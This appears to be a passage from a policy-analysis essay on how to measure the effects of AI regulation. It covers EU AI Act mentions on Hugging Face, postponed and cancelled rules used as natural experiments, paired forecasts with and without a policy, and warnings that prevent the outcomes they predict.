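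There is direct evidence that one developer acted early. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and found a notice about the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. Their developer had retired them partly to get ahead of the Act's 2026 requirements. A study that sampled only the models available in August 2026 would miss this reaction because it would exclude the retired models.

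Of more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of these claimed compliance or said who was responsible for it, usually without explaining how anyone had complied. The search was done once, about a month after enforcement became possible, so there is no earlier count to compare it with. The count is also weak evidence of how developers behave, because they can comply without mentioning the Act and many of its duties don't apply to most of the models on the site.

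### What a postponed rule can reveal

The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems on November 19, 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The delay became law on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the requirements were due to start. The trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

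American rules changed too. In 2025, Colorado postponed the start of its AI Act from February to June 2026. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required licences for chip exports to many more countries.

Postponing a rule changes what companies expect without changing the technology. If they were preparing because of the rule, they should slow down when they learn of the delay. The EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties but kept the August 2026 date for most of the transparency duties, so researchers could track how much the same companies spend on each group.

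| Preparation for the postponed duties | Preparation for the duties that kept their date | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Continues | Companies were acting because of the rule |
| Continues | Continues | Companies had other reasons, or stopping would save little |
| Slows | Slows | A common cause, such as tighter budgets or doubts about the whole Act |

Companies can anticipate a delay too, so the comparison should start in November 2025, or earlier if they had heard rumours. By July 2026, few can have been surprised by the delay.

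Companies may also react only slightly to a delay even when they are anticipating a rule. If they discounted future rules as steeply as the doctors Malani and Reif studied, with q = 0.735 a year, a 16-month delay would leave about two-thirds of their incentive to prepare (0.735^(16/12) ≈ 0.66).

Governments don't choose which rules to postpone at random. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. Companies may have been slow to prepare from the start because they did not yet know what to do, and researchers could mistake that slowness for a reaction to the delay.

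A cancellation is more informative because it removes the whole incentive to prepare and shows which early reactions companies reverse. A company can reassign its compliance staff within weeks, but it is less likely to bring back a retired model or undo a costly redesign. If legislators weaken a rule before it starts, the test is similar but smaller, because companies should scale back only the preparations that the final version no longer requires.

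### Forecasts that already contain the policy

A forecast can replace the missing baseline only if it predicts what would happen without the policy. Suppose that in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, forecasters predicted that 15 companies would have a framework a year later. If 15 do, the forecast's accuracy is no evidence of what the law achieved, because the forecasters would already have included whatever effect they expected, even none.

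In a paired forecast, each forecaster gives two numbers before the government announces its decision, one for a future with the policy and one for a future without it. For example, a forecaster might expect 15 companies to have a framework if the law passes and 12 if it fails, which implies an effect of 3 companies. Because forecasters record both numbers before the announcement, they can't change the second one afterward to make the policy look better or worse.

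These paired forecasts are hard to score because only one number in each pair can be checked against what happened. If the law passes and 15 companies have a framework, a forecaster who predicted 15 with the law and 12 without it was right about the number that can be checked. So was one who predicted 15 either way, even though the first forecaster predicted an effect of 3 companies and the second predicted none. Forecasts of capability are easier to score, because a single test result is enough.

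Forecasting the effects of many bills can help. Some will pass and others will fail, so forecasters build a track record on both what happens if a bill passes and what happens if it fails. But the bills that fail must resemble those that pass, or accuracy on one group is weak evidence of accuracy on the other. A government could create comparable groups by choosing at random which companies a new rule covers first.

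The difference between the two numbers can also reflect the reason a law passed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident before the vote. The law passes with a probability of 90% after an accident and 20% otherwise. An accident raises companies' safety spending from 10 to 20, and the law itself has no effect. If the law passes, the probability that there was an accident is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.53

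If the law fails to pass, the probability of an accident is about 0.03. Accurate forecasters would therefore predict spending of 15.3 with the law and 10.3 without it. The law would appear to raise spending by 5 even though it has no effect. Asking forecasters for one pair of predictions assuming an accident and another assuming no accident removes the error, because the two numbers in each pair would then be equal.

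### Warnings that change the outcome

People may also act on a forecast and so make it look wrong, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Suppose researchers warn of a 40% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack within a year, and companies respond with protections that reduce the risk to 10%. There will probably be no attack, and the warning will look like a false alarm. The chance of no attack is 90% whether the protections worked or the risk was only 10% all along, so a year without an attack isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

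The *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. If software makers fix them in time and few attacks follow, people may conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

A better test would compare computers whose owners didn't install the repairs with similar computers whose owners did. If attackers break into the unrepaired computers far more often, the warning was probably justified. If they break into neither group, the danger may have been small, but attackers may also have given up on those vulnerabilities because so few computers still had them.

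Whoever issues a warning can reduce the confusion by publishing two forecasts, such as a 40% chance of the problem if companies do nothing and a 10% chance if they make specified repairs by a certain date. After widespread repairs, a year without the problem would support the second forecast but leave the first untested.
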